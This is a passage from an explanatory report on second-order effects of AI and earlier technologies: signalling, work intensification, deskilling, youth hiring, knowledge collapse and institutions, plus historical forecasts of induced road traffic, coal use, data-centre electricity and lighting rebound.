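- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors must put their names on their papers, which used to be anonymous during review.
- The organisers publish every submission.
- An author must record a video explaining the work.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI, but must say how.

The limit of five affects only the most prolific authors. The video requirement restores some of the effort that AI removed. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and show a human author, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. An author who generates a paper in an afternoon still has to understand the proof well enough to explain it. The rule also burdens authors who understand their work but speak poorly on camera. Papers without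 a video by November 16 count as withdrawn, so the committee may have fewer than 1,665 to judge.

Publishing submissions helps reviewers because they can ask a language model to look for errors in a paper without breaching confidentiality. This adds to the conference's capacity for review, but AI can't add much to the time for talks or to the audience's attention.

### Cover letters that stopped informing employers

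The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how effort can serve as a signal. Suppose a carefully tailored application raises a worker's expected earnings by $10. Writing it takes $5 worth of time for a skilled programmer, who quickly sees what the job requires, and $20 worth for an unskilled one. Only the skilled programmer writes it, so the employer can tell the two apart without understanding programming. If AI cuts the cost to a few cents for both, both send a tailored application and the employer learns nothing from it.

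Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this in *Making Talk Cheap*, using data from Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs with a price and a short letter. They used a language model to score how closely letters for coding jobs addressed the advertised job. Before language models became common, a letter one standard deviation more tailored than average improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, on bids that ranged from $30 to $250. Tailored letters also predicted who would complete the work. After language models became common, employers valued tailored letters much less, and the letters no longer predicted who would complete the work.

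Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect on hiring by building a model of the market from data collected before language models and then removing the letters. Employers in the simulation hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. This was partly because better programmers tended to ask for more money, and without a letter to justify it they lost to cheaper rivals. Average simulated wages fell by 5%.

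In the simulation, however, the combined benefit to employers and workers fell by only 1%. Employers came out slightly ahead because lower wages more than made up for weaker workers, and workers saved the time they used to spend writing. Most of the harm fell on skilled workers who could no longer prove their skill.

Employers in a real market can look for other signals. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a tool that writes a cover letter with one click, which Freelancer.com gave to some of its members in April 2023. The link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%. Employers relied more on reputation scores, which summarise a worker's past jobs on the site. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or wages over the next five months.

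This is consistent with the simulation's main result, because the same number of people can find work at the same average pay even if employers choose less able workers. Galdin and Silbert also estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in ability, so reputation may be a poor replacement for the letter. Reputation doesn't help newcomers, for whom a good letter was one of the few ways to get a first job.

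Freelancer.com limits how many bids each member can make in a month, so these studies mainly show the loss of a signal. Applicants to most employers face no such limit. Cui and colleagues mention that LinkedIn reported 45% more job applications in 2025 than in the year before. An employer with twice as many applications and less information in each has to spend more time on interviews or pick almost at random.

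### More work for the people who use AI

AI may not save users the time they expect, even if it does every task as promised. Ruth Schwartz Cowan, a historian of technology, described an older case in *More Work for Mother* (1983). Household machines made many chores easier, but American housewives kept working long hours. With washing machines, families expected clean clothes more often, and mothers took over washing they had once sent out to laundresses. Iron stoves used less fuel, which mainly saved work for the men who chopped the wood.

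AI may be leading office workers to do more work. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months observing an American technology company with 200 employees and interviewed more than 40 of them. ITPro reports that the company offered AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them. Ye described three changes in an interview with Laura Counts. People took on tasks that a colleague would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so their breaks disappeared. They also worked on several jobs at once, with AI agents running in the background while they attended meetings.

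Suppose an employee writes eight reports a day, at an hour each, and AI halves the time per report. The expected saving is four hours. If the employee now writes 18 reports, the work takes nine hours, and the rebound is 125% of the expected saving. The employee may enjoy this at first, and people at the company described a sense of momentum. But Ye warns that employers come to treat the extra output as normal. One person's enthusiasm then burdens colleagues, who have to match the output or look slow.

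The study can't show how common this is. Ye and Ranganathan describe it as work in progress, and it covers one company in a fast-moving industry, with no similar company without AI for comparison. The software developer Willison (2026) recognised the effect from his own work and called the productivity boost exhausting, but other people may finish early and not mention it.

Scientists report something similar on a larger scale. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of that time back into research. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), that 46% of those who save time use more than a quarter of it to verify what the AI produced.

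About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about a quarter who said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as experiments and data collection. The survey recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, and respondents estimated their own savings. But one would expect this pattern when only part of a job gets faster. If thinking of a hypothesis takes a fifth of a project and testing it takes the rest, a machine that supplies hypotheses instantly lets a laboratory finish only 25% more projects.

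A backlog of hypotheses does less harm than a backlog of lawsuits, because nobody is waiting for a ruling on a hypothesis. A biologist with 50 ideas and time to test five may do better than one with five ideas, if there is a quick way to tell which are promising. Without a quick way to tell, the extra ideas take time to sort and may crowd out good ones. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) names validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders. Mathematicians can check a proof against formal rules, but biologists still have to make a protein and test it in living cells to learn what it does.

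## Whether AI use erodes human skills and the alternatives to AI

People need skill to check what AI produces, and they usually gain it by doing similar work themselves. When AI does that work, they may lose the skill or never gain it. A doctor who relies on software to spot growths may become worse at spotting them alone, and a student who has a chatbot solve algebra exercises may never learn algebra. People can also lose the alternatives to AI. For example, a website where programmers answer each other's questions may lose so many contributors that people who still prefer it stop getting answers.

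Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it again. How much the loss matters therefore depends on whether people will ever have to manage without AI, who suffers if they can't, and how long recovery would take.

### Experienced doctors

The best-known evidence of declining skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared only examinations done without AI, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.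 If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found in about one patient in 17.

The study has no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so a change in the season or the mix of patients, or an existing trend, could explain some of the fall. The estimate is also imprecise, and the true fall could be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI.

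A Norwegian trial has since reached a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 examinations before they had the software, while they used it and after they gave it up. The trial recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
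|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing access to the software than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on their other patients. Doctors who have the software on some days may start waiting for it to mark a spot, and may lose this habit once they no longer have it. If so, the Polish doctors had become less attentive but had not lost their ability.

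The Norwegian evidence has weaknesses too. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors had on average 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could hide a loss of skill. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase. For the experienced group, the results rule out a decline as large as the Polish estimate, but not a fall from 28% to about 23%.

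Patients lose little as long as the software is always available and works. The harm falls on patients whose doctor has to work without it, perhaps during a fault or at another clinic, and they are unlikely to find out. The doctors' loss of skill is probably reversible, if the Norwegian doctors are typical. Many hospitals also already record detection rates, so they could notice a decline more easily than most employers.

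### Students and programmers

Beginners who rely on AI have no earlier skill to return to. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when beginners practise with AI. Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023. Some classes practised with an ordinary version of ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints but withheld the answer, and some without AI. Afterwards everyone took a test without AI.

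The students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on the test. The students with the hint-giving tutor solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those without AI. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used ordinary ChatGPT as a crutch.

KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* explains that the tutor also received the right solutions in advance, while ordinary ChatGPT solved only about half of the problems correctly. Some students may have done badly because they had studied wrong methods. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which removes that cause of harm but makes copying more tempting. Although students did better in practice with the tutor, it produced no extra learning.

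Students who had used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. They therefore had no reason to go back to topics they had not understood. The harm falls mainly on the students themselves, and a teacher could fairly easily repair the damage from the experiment's four sessions, but the experiment can't show what happens to someone who studies this way for ten years. FutureEd reports that a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, adds to the evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning, but the paper leaves open how large the harm is.

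*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, found a similar effect among adults. It gave 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, a task that required a software library they had never used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help. On a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The group with the assistant finished the task about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

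The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding out why code doesn't work), a skill programmers need to supervise AI. Participants who asked the assistant to explain ideas did much better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have done better because they were keener to learn.

Some workers do learn from AI. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied customer service staff who received suggested replies from an AI system during customer conversations. The least experienced staff gained the most. When the system broke down, staff who had used it still worked faster than they had before they got it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. Dozens of times a day, they could see a good reply, send it and watch how the customer reacted, which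 taught them much more than a student learns by copying out a solution.

A widely reported experiment that measured brain activity adds little to the evidence on whether AI use erodes skills. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) found weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote essays with AI, and most of them could not quote from their own essays afterwards. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that the study was small and short, and that neuroscientists dispute whether such measurements indicate impairment.

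A programmer who never learned to debug can ask AI to do it as long as AI stays reliable, but if it fails on an unusual problem, the programmer's employer and the software's users suffer the consequences. An adult can still learn the skill later if someone experienced is available and has a reason to teach it.

### First jobs as training

Professionals learn much of what they know in their first jobs, where they do routine work and a senior colleague corrects it. AI is good at routine work, so employers may stop paying beginners to do it. Employers would save money now but have fewer experts to hire in twenty years.

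The most detailed evidence on entry-level hiring comes from American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*). From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in other occupations. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). About half of that gap comes from growth in the other occupations.

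Some of the details fit AI as the cause. Experienced workers in exposed occupations show no comparable gap. Employers have hired fewer young people but have not dismissed more of them. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment has stayed level or risen where they mostly use it to assist with tasks. The gap was 15% in July 2025 and has widened since, long after interest rates peaked.

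Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless say that they have not estimated a causal effect. The more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for how much education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll records. The payroll records cover only firms that survived the whole period, and they overrepresent large firms.

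French data show a similar decline in hiring but no clear loss of jobs overall. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts also ended, and firms that used AI intensively employed about as many people as other firms.

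Hiring of young people could also have fallen because fewer workers were leaving their jobs. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, and 15 leave each year. If jobs elsewhere become scarce and only 10 leave, the firm needs to hire only 10 people instead of 15 to stay the same size. Young people suffer most because they make up most of the new recruits, even if AI has replaced nobody. This would not explain why hiring fell more in occupations exposed to AI, unless workers there had also become more reluctant to leave.

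Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused the decline in youth hiring in Canada (CityNews, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, 2026). Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Remote work is another possible cause. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) describes research suggesting that working from home weakens employers' incentive to hire young people, who are presumably harder to train from a distance. The two causes are difficult to separate because jobs that people can do from home are also easier to automate (Journal du Net, *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA*, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a gap after adjusting for remote work.

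Even if AI caused the whole 19% gap, the supply of experts would barely have changed yet. If careers last 40 years and four yearly cohorts of beginners have each been 19% smaller than usual, the profession ends up with about 2% fewer members. If the gap lasts a whole generation, the shortfall reaches 19%. Whether that matters also depends on demand, because under Bessen's model of automation, cheaper services can either raise or lower the number of workers an industry needs.

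For now the harm falls on young people who can't find a first job. If AI later proves less capable than employers expected, the employers' clients and patients will be harmed too. A single firm has little reason to prevent this, since it would have to pay to train beginners but can hire experts whom other firms have trained. Employers could start recruiting again at any time, but new recruits would need years to gain experience, and senior colleagues to learn from.

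### Sites that depend on contributors

Programmers who got stuck used to post questions on Stack Overflow, a public website where other programmers answered them and anyone with the same problem could find the answers later. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that activity there fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release. They compared the site with similar forums where ChatGPT was less useful or less available, so a general decline in online forums would not explain the fall. Contributions fell by similar amounts among experienced and inexperienced users, which means that ChatGPT was replacing more than beginners' questions. Kallel and El Louadi report that the decline has continued.

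Wikipedia may be losing contributors in the same way. Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that people read and wrote fewer articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

Nobody has shown that programmers know less as a result. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and companies' internal pages. If it has, much less knowledge has been lost overall, but someone searching the web is little better off, because they can't read another person's chat.

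In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the social critic Ivan Illich described where such a decline can lead. If one company sells all the cars in a city, it has an ordinary monopoly, and people who dislike its cars can still walk. But once most people drive, shops and workplaces move so far apart that people can no longer reach them on foot. Illich called this a radical monopoly. It can exist even if dozens of companies compete to sell cars, because people can no longer do without a car.

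AI would have a radical monopoly on programming help if people could no longer get answers without it. That has not happened, since programmers still have colleagues, manuals and Stack Overflow's old answers. But those answers go out of date as software changes. People who can't use a chatbot, perhaps because their employer forbids it, lose a source of help even if AI works perfectly for everyone else. If AI became expensive or unreliable, its users would also find Stack Overflow less active than when they left it.

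The decline could be hard to reverse. Experts visit the site for interesting questions, and people post questions there because experts answer them. Each departure therefore makes the site less useful to those who remain, just as each lost passenger makes the railway less useful to the others in the Downs–Thomson paradox. A few programmers who returned on their own would find few others there, so a recovery requires many people to come back at about the same time.

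### A model of knowledge collapse

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model mathematically what would happen if people stopped contributing in many fields. In the model, good decisions require both general knowledge that a whole community shares, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge about one case, such as a patient's symptoms.

A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and, as a side effect, adds a little to general medical knowledge, which mostly benefits other people. Accurate AI advice about the patient improves the doctor's decision but leaves less reason to work through the case. As more doctors rely on the advice instead, general knowledge goes out of date faster than they replace it. With less general knowledge to draw on, studying a case becomes less useful, so doctors put even less effort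 into it.

Whether knowledge merely shrinks or disappears depends on how strongly people respond. In the model, an amount of effort e costs e^α ÷ α. People increase their effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains them. If R is that gain, their effort is

e = R^(1/(α − 1))

General knowledge can fall to zero only if α − 1 is below one quarter. The elasticity of effort is then above 4, so a 10% drop in the reward cuts effort by more than a third. If people respond less strongly, better AI still reduces the community's general knowledge, but not to zero.

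A simplified example shows how a collapse could start. Suppose that a field has 100 units of general knowledge, that a tenth of it goes out of date each year, and that with a stock of K people add 12.5K² ÷ (2,500 + K²) units a year. At 100 they add exactly the 10 units that the field loses. AI then reduces the amount they add at every level of K:

| Reduction in effort | Stock settles at | Stock collapses if it falls below |
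|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 25 |
| 10% | 82 | 30 |
| 20% | 50 | 50 |
| 25% | 0 | collapses from any level |

A 20% reduction eventually halves the stock, and a slightly larger one destroys it. With these numbers, the stock takes more than sixty years to halve after a 25% reduction, and people get accurate advice about their own cases throughout that time.

In this example, the damage is reversible only while the stock is above 25, the tipping point without AI. Suppose AI has reduced effort by 10% and a shock has cut the stock to 28. The stock keeps falling if people keep using AI, but recovers if they give it up. Once the stock is above 30, they can use AI again. If the stock has already fallen to 20, it will not recover even if people give AI up completely. According to the MIT Stone Center, the full model also supports a temporary moratorium to rebuild knowledge, followed by a permanent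 limit on AI's accuracy.

The model shows that a collapse is possible under certain assumptions, but nobody knows whether they hold. Kallel and El Louadi stress that no one has measured the elasticity of effort, on which the result depends. Professional duty and curiosity may keep people working on hard cases even when they could ask a machine. People may also spend the time they save on harder problems and add more to general knowledge than before. There is mild evidence for this in the Google and MIT survey, where scientists put most of their saved time back into research.

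The basic version of the model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. This is out of date in at least some fields, since the organisers of STOC now receive AI-assisted papers that solve important open problems. When Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model to include AI-generated knowledge, they find that some general knowledge survives a collapse, but their results otherwise hold unless AI can fully replace human effort. Another assumption, that specific advice is worthless without general knowledge, seems too strong because a patient who knows no medicine still benefits from taking the right pill.

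Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model belongs to a single generation and behaves identically. Real communities include older people who pass on what they know, and Robbins argues that including them would change the results about collapse. Older people could slow a collapse, but they need beginners to teach. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a model by Ide (2025) in which firms that automate entry-level work interrupt this kind of teaching. If employers have begun to hire fewer beginners because of AI, older experts offer less protection than Robbins expects.

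### Courts, universities and newspapers

Institutions also depend on people who learn how they work and maintain them. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) argues that AI is "a death sentence" for the rule of law, universities and the free press. The paper uses "institution" to mean the norms, roles and rules that people in a field share, as well as the organisations that employ them. For example, people accept a court's judgments partly because a judge heard both sides and gave reasons.

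Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, describe three kinds of damage. People who hand their thinking to AI stop passing on expertise. AI also removes the points in a decision when a colleague might have objected or changed somebody's mind. People who deal mostly with machines that adapt to them lose the habit of dealing with each other. Stanford CIS's *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* adds that, in their view, AI mostly does this damage while working as intended.

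If a reporter drafts a story with AI and an editor checks it with AI, the two don't argue about whether to publish it, and the reporter doesn't learn how the editor thinks. Testing the output wouldn't reveal this loss, because the story may be just as accurate as before. This is an aggregate harm similar in type to gradual disempowerment, in which institutions stop needing the people they serve.

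In an abstract reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, argues that Hartzog and Silbey seem to compare AI with ideal institutions, when real universities and courts often fall short. Someone who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect AI and no help. For example, AI made the courts more open to Nan Zhong, who used it to sue four universities after failing to find a lawyer.

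Perlman's objection is a convincing reply to the claim that AI is bound to destroy institutions. It is less convincing against the claim that AI interrupts how people learn a profession, because even a badly run newspaper needs experienced editors. The entry-level hiring data are relevant to this second claim but don't yet settle it.

Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both essays for Jotwell in April 2026, thinks the decline began before AI. His example is the New York Times, where in 2020 reporters protested against the editor of the opinion pages, a separate department, and the publisher gave in. He suspects that AI may be speeding up an existing loss of commitment to institutions. If he is right, it will be hard to tell how much of the damage AI has caused, and restricting AI would not be enough to reverse it.

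Refusing a new technology can also destroy an institution. Horwitz recalls that newspaper typesetters went on strike against computers, failed to keep them out, and helped put four newspapers out of business.

He reads the dispute as one about how to act under uncertainty. Perlman wants to weigh the costs and benefits of each use of AI, while Hartzog and Silbey think the possible loss is so severe and permanent that it calls for precaution. They argue most convincingly that the loss would be permanent. A newspaper can buy new software in a week, but young reporters learn from older ones when to distrust a source, and after a generation without recruits the older ones will have retired. They are least convincing about how likely the loss is, because they argue mainly from how AI systems are designed and not from measurements of institutions that have adopted them. Researchers could begin to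 test this likelihood by comparing newsrooms or courts that adopted AI at different times, and recording how many beginners each one trains and how often colleagues overturn each other's decisions.

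## Which second-order effects were forecast correctly

It may take a generation to find out whether Hartzog and Silbey are right about courts and newspapers, but we can already check many older forecasts of second-order effects, which arise from how people respond to a technology. People have been making such forecasts since at least the 1860s.

A forecast can be right about the direction of a change but wrong about its size or timing. Hinton, for example, says his prediction about radiologists was wrong only about timing. Direction is the easiest of the three to get right. Demand for most things has grown since the nineteenth century, so someone who always predicted growth would usually have been right about direction without knowing anything about rebound.

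### How British officials stopped counting induced traffic

When the Great West Road opened in London in 1925, it immediately carried four and a half times as many vehicles as the old route, and traffic on the old route did not fall. *Impact of Induced Demand on Benefits* (Goodwin, 2026), a paper for the UK's transport department, reports that a 1938 Ministry of Transport study used this to illustrate how "new roads create new traffic". Goodwin writes in *Induced traffic again. And again. And again* (2006) that people soon forgot the idea and researchers rediscovered it in 1958 and 1963. In 1968 the ministry advised its engineers that large road schemes had often attracted 5% to 25% more traffic than the normal forecast.

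Then, in the late 1970s, the ministry decided that new roads did not noticeably affect the amount of traffic, except in a few cases, such as estuary bridges. Goodwin has not found out exactly when or why, and knows of no published evidence for the change. People have suggested to him that officials wanted simpler models, or a stronger case for roads they thought essential. As a result of the change, according to *User Response to New Road Capacity*, a review for the government's road research laboratory, planners took the number of trips and their destinations as given and assumed that a new road would change only drivers' routes.

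Objectors had little chance of correcting this. In 1980 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the government's position that nobody could challenge its traffic forecasts at a public inquiry into a road, because the forecasts were in effect policy.

The government eventually asked its Standing Advisory Committee on Trunk Road Assessment (SACTRA), of which Goodwin was a member, to look at the evidence. The committee reported in 1994 that new roads induce traffic. Travelwest's *Induced motor traffic* (2020) gives the report's best-known figures. Traffic averaged 10.4% above forecast on 151 improved roads and 16.4% above on 85 other routes that the improvements were supposed to relieve. Drivers switching from the old roads to the new ones could not explain an excess on both.

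The department's other explanation was that its 1984 national forecast had underestimated traffic growth everywhere. This objection was serious because the central forecast was for 29% growth between 1982 and 1995, but traffic grew by 51%, so by 1995 there was 17% more traffic than expected even without any induced traffic. The committee questioned the department's proposed correction, but the data were too poor to settle the matter. The committee's conclusion was still well supported because it also used many other kinds of evidence, including studies of how drivers respond to fuel prices, surveys of road users and tests with traffic models.

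The government published the report that December. According to Hansard (1994), the record of Parliament, the transport secretary accepted that traffic might rise by more than official appraisals allowed, but maintained that new roads generated few entirely new trips. By March 1996, officials had provisionally reassessed 64 schemes and generally expected less than 10% induced traffic (Hansard, 1996).

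So the ministry's 1968 advice was about right, and the assumption that replaced it for some fifteen years was wrong. Norwegian planners seem to have made the same mistake. Welde and Odeck (2011) found in *Do Planners Get it Right?* that the planners' traffic forecasts were fairly accurate for toll roads but generally too low for free ones, perhaps because they ignored induced traffic. This fits the European finding that tolls reduce induced traffic.

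### Forecasts for roads that nobody built

To estimate the benefit of a new road, planners also have to forecast traffic without it. Researchers rarely check this forecast because once the road opens, nobody can observe what traffic would have been otherwise. In *Roads to nowhere*, Nicolaisen and Næss (2015) were able to check it for 35 Danish and British projects that planners had cancelled or delayed, or where traffic could be counted shortly before the road opened.

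In a 2013 conference paper, an earlier version of the study, Nicolaisen and Næss reported that actual traffic averaged 7% below the forecast. Individual results ranged from 34% below to 21% above. The average error is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 11% below the forecast.

Nicolaisen and Næss could not establish the cause, but they suspect that planners let traffic grow at a fixed yearly rate however congested the road became. Drivers start to avoid a road when it gets slow. If the suspicion is right, this mistake and the neglect of induced traffic both come from assuming that congestion doesn't affect demand. Planners who assume this will expect too much traffic on a congested road and too little on a widened one, and both errors make the project look more useful than it is.

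When a road is nearly full, an error of a few per cent in a traffic forecast can greatly distort the estimate of how much time a new road would save. Nicolaisen and Næss give the example of a motorway lane that can carry 2,000 vehicles an hour. At 1,900 vehicles, speed drops by 21%, but at 1,995 it drops by 43%. If a new road restored a normal speed of 100 km/h, a driver travelling 10 kilometres would save 1.6 minutes at the lower traffic level and 4.5 minutes at the higher one. A planner who overestimated traffic by 5% would therefore promise nearly three times the real saving.

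Errors of this kind can also hide induced traffic. Suppose planners predict 100 vehicles whether or not a new road is built. Without the road there would have been 93, and with it there are 105. The road has induced 12 vehicles, but someone who compares the outcome with the forecast will find only 5. If there would have been 80 without the road and there are 95 with it, the road has induced 15 vehicles, but the same comparison will show none.

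Something like this happened in England after 2002, when the agency now called National Highways began evaluating its completed roads. According to Goodwin, it looked for induced traffic by comparing actual traffic with the forecast, and reported no sign of any on most schemes. But every national forecast in that period was too high, so this comparison could miss induced traffic. Critics instead compared improved roads with similar unimproved ones nearby, and found about as much induced traffic as SACTRA had, or more. National Highways adopted their approach in 2024.

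The 1989 national forecast, which the government used to justify a much larger road programme, was especially far off. Its central projection was that traffic would grow by 112% by 2025, and its lowest was 83%, but traffic grew by only 44%. The economy had grown more slowly than the Treasury expected, and each new generation of young people since the early 1990s had driven less than the one before. The pandemic also reduced traffic, but the forecast was already too high by then. The official forecasts made in 1965 and 1974 for 1995 were much more accurate, each within about one percentage point of the actual growth.

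### Jevons's coal projection

In *The Coal Question*, Jevons calculated how much coal Britain would need if its output kept growing by 3.5% a year, roughly its recent rate. He started from 83.6 million tons in 1861. His figures and the actual output of British mines, in millions of tons, were:

| Year | Jevons's projection | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 118 | 117 |
| 1891 | 235 | 185 |
| 1911 | 467 | 272 |
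| 1961 | 2,607 | about 190 |

The projection was almost exactly right after ten years but nearly 14 times the actual figure after a hundred. Output peaked in 1913 at 287 million tons, about a third of which went to foreign customers or to ships trading abroad.

Jevons forecast that growth in coal use would have to slow within a century, because miners would have to dig deeper and coal would become more expensive. He calculated that growth at this rate would use up about 100 billion tons by 1970, more than the 83 billion that a leading geologist thought miners could reach, so he did not expect the later figures to come true.

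Growth did slow, but mainly for other reasons. Foreign customers found other suppliers, and oil and gas later replaced coal in ships, trains and homes. Jevons had considered petroleum as a substitute and dismissed it because he thought the supply was too limited and uncertain.

These figures are also little evidence of whether efficiency raises coal consumption, as he claimed. Output rose for another half century while engines improved, as he predicted, but Britain's population and trade were growing too. A simple extrapolation that ignored efficiency would have matched the accuracy of his forecast for 1871 and been as far off for 1961.

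### The internet and the electricity grid

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in *Forbes* that the internet would need much more coal. They estimated that the internet already used 8% of American electricity, and that all computers and chips used 13%. American Scientist's *The Computer and the Dynamo* quotes their forecast that "half of the electric grid" would power the digital economy within a decade.

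Electricity use by data centres grew, but only to about 2% of the American total by 2010, according to slides by NASEO (2026), an association of state energy officials. That figure leaves out home and office computers, which Huber and Mills included. A fairer comparison is with all computing, which used about 6% of the world's electricity in 2024, fifteen years after the forecast was due to come true, according to *New report out today* (Koomey, 2026).

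Huber and Mills started from a figure that was far too high. They assumed that at least 100 million machines on the internet together used 290 billion kilowatt-hours a year. For 100 million machines, that would average about 330 watts each, day and night, although most people switched their computers off. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory later found that the claim overstated energy use about eightfold, according to RMI's *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*. RMI is not neutral, because its co-founder, Lovins, was the main critic. RMI also points out that Huber and Mills prepared the original paper for a group funded by a coal-centred association.

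A starting figure eight times too high makes the forecast total eight times too high, even if the growth forecast is perfect. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory later published a complaint that the numbers had become conventional wisdom despite repeated attempts to refute them.

In the article reprinted in *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999), Huber and Mills also calculated that creating, storing and moving two megabytes of data took a pound of coal. At that rate, streaming a three-gigabyte film today would take 1,500 pounds. Mytton, in *How much energy do data centers use?*, says that forecasting total energy use from past energy per unit of data is a common error. Equipment becomes more efficient, and much of a network's power use does not depend on how much data it carries.

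Other forecasters repeated the error in the 2010s. Masanet and colleagues (2020) estimated data centre energy use from the number and type of machines in operation. AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020) reports their finding that energy use rose by only about 6% between 2010 and 2018, to 205 TWh, or 1% of the world's electricity. Arman Shehabi, one of the researchers, said in Northwestern's *Data centers use less energy than you think* (2020) that less detailed studies had predicted rapid growth because they did not fully consider past efficiency gains.

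Data centres' total energy use rose only 6% from 2010 to 2018, but the rebound could still have been large. By Masanet and colleagues' measure, data centres did about 6.5 times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010, so the energy used per unit of work fell by about 84%. If computing use would have stayed at its 2010 level without that gain, efficiency should have cut energy use by 84%, and the 6% rise means a rebound of 107%. If computing use would have grown just as much anyway, the rebound was zero and efficiency prevented a roughly sixfold increase in energy use. Either way, the forecasts of soaring electricity demand were wrong.

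Koomey's figures show that data centres' share of American electricity rose from about 2% in 2020 to 4.4% in 2023, so anyone who had projected the flat trend of the 2010s into the 2020s would also have been badly wrong. The IEA's projection that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030 can't be judged yet.

### Efficient lamps and brighter nights

In 2010 Jeff Tsao of Sandia National Laboratories and several colleagues, including the economist Harry Saunders, studied how much light people had used over three centuries, from candles to fluorescent tubes. They found that the price and income elasticities of demand for light had both been close to 1, which means people spent a roughly constant share of their income on light, however cheap it became.

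Suppose that this pattern continues, that electricity is the only cost of lighting, and that new lamps are three times as efficient. People then use three times as much light with the same amount of electricity. If their incomes also double, they use six times as much light and twice as much electricity. With the old lamps, they would use only twice as much light, but their electricity use would still double. The rebound is 100%, so the better lamps save no electricity, and the whole increase comes from higher incomes.

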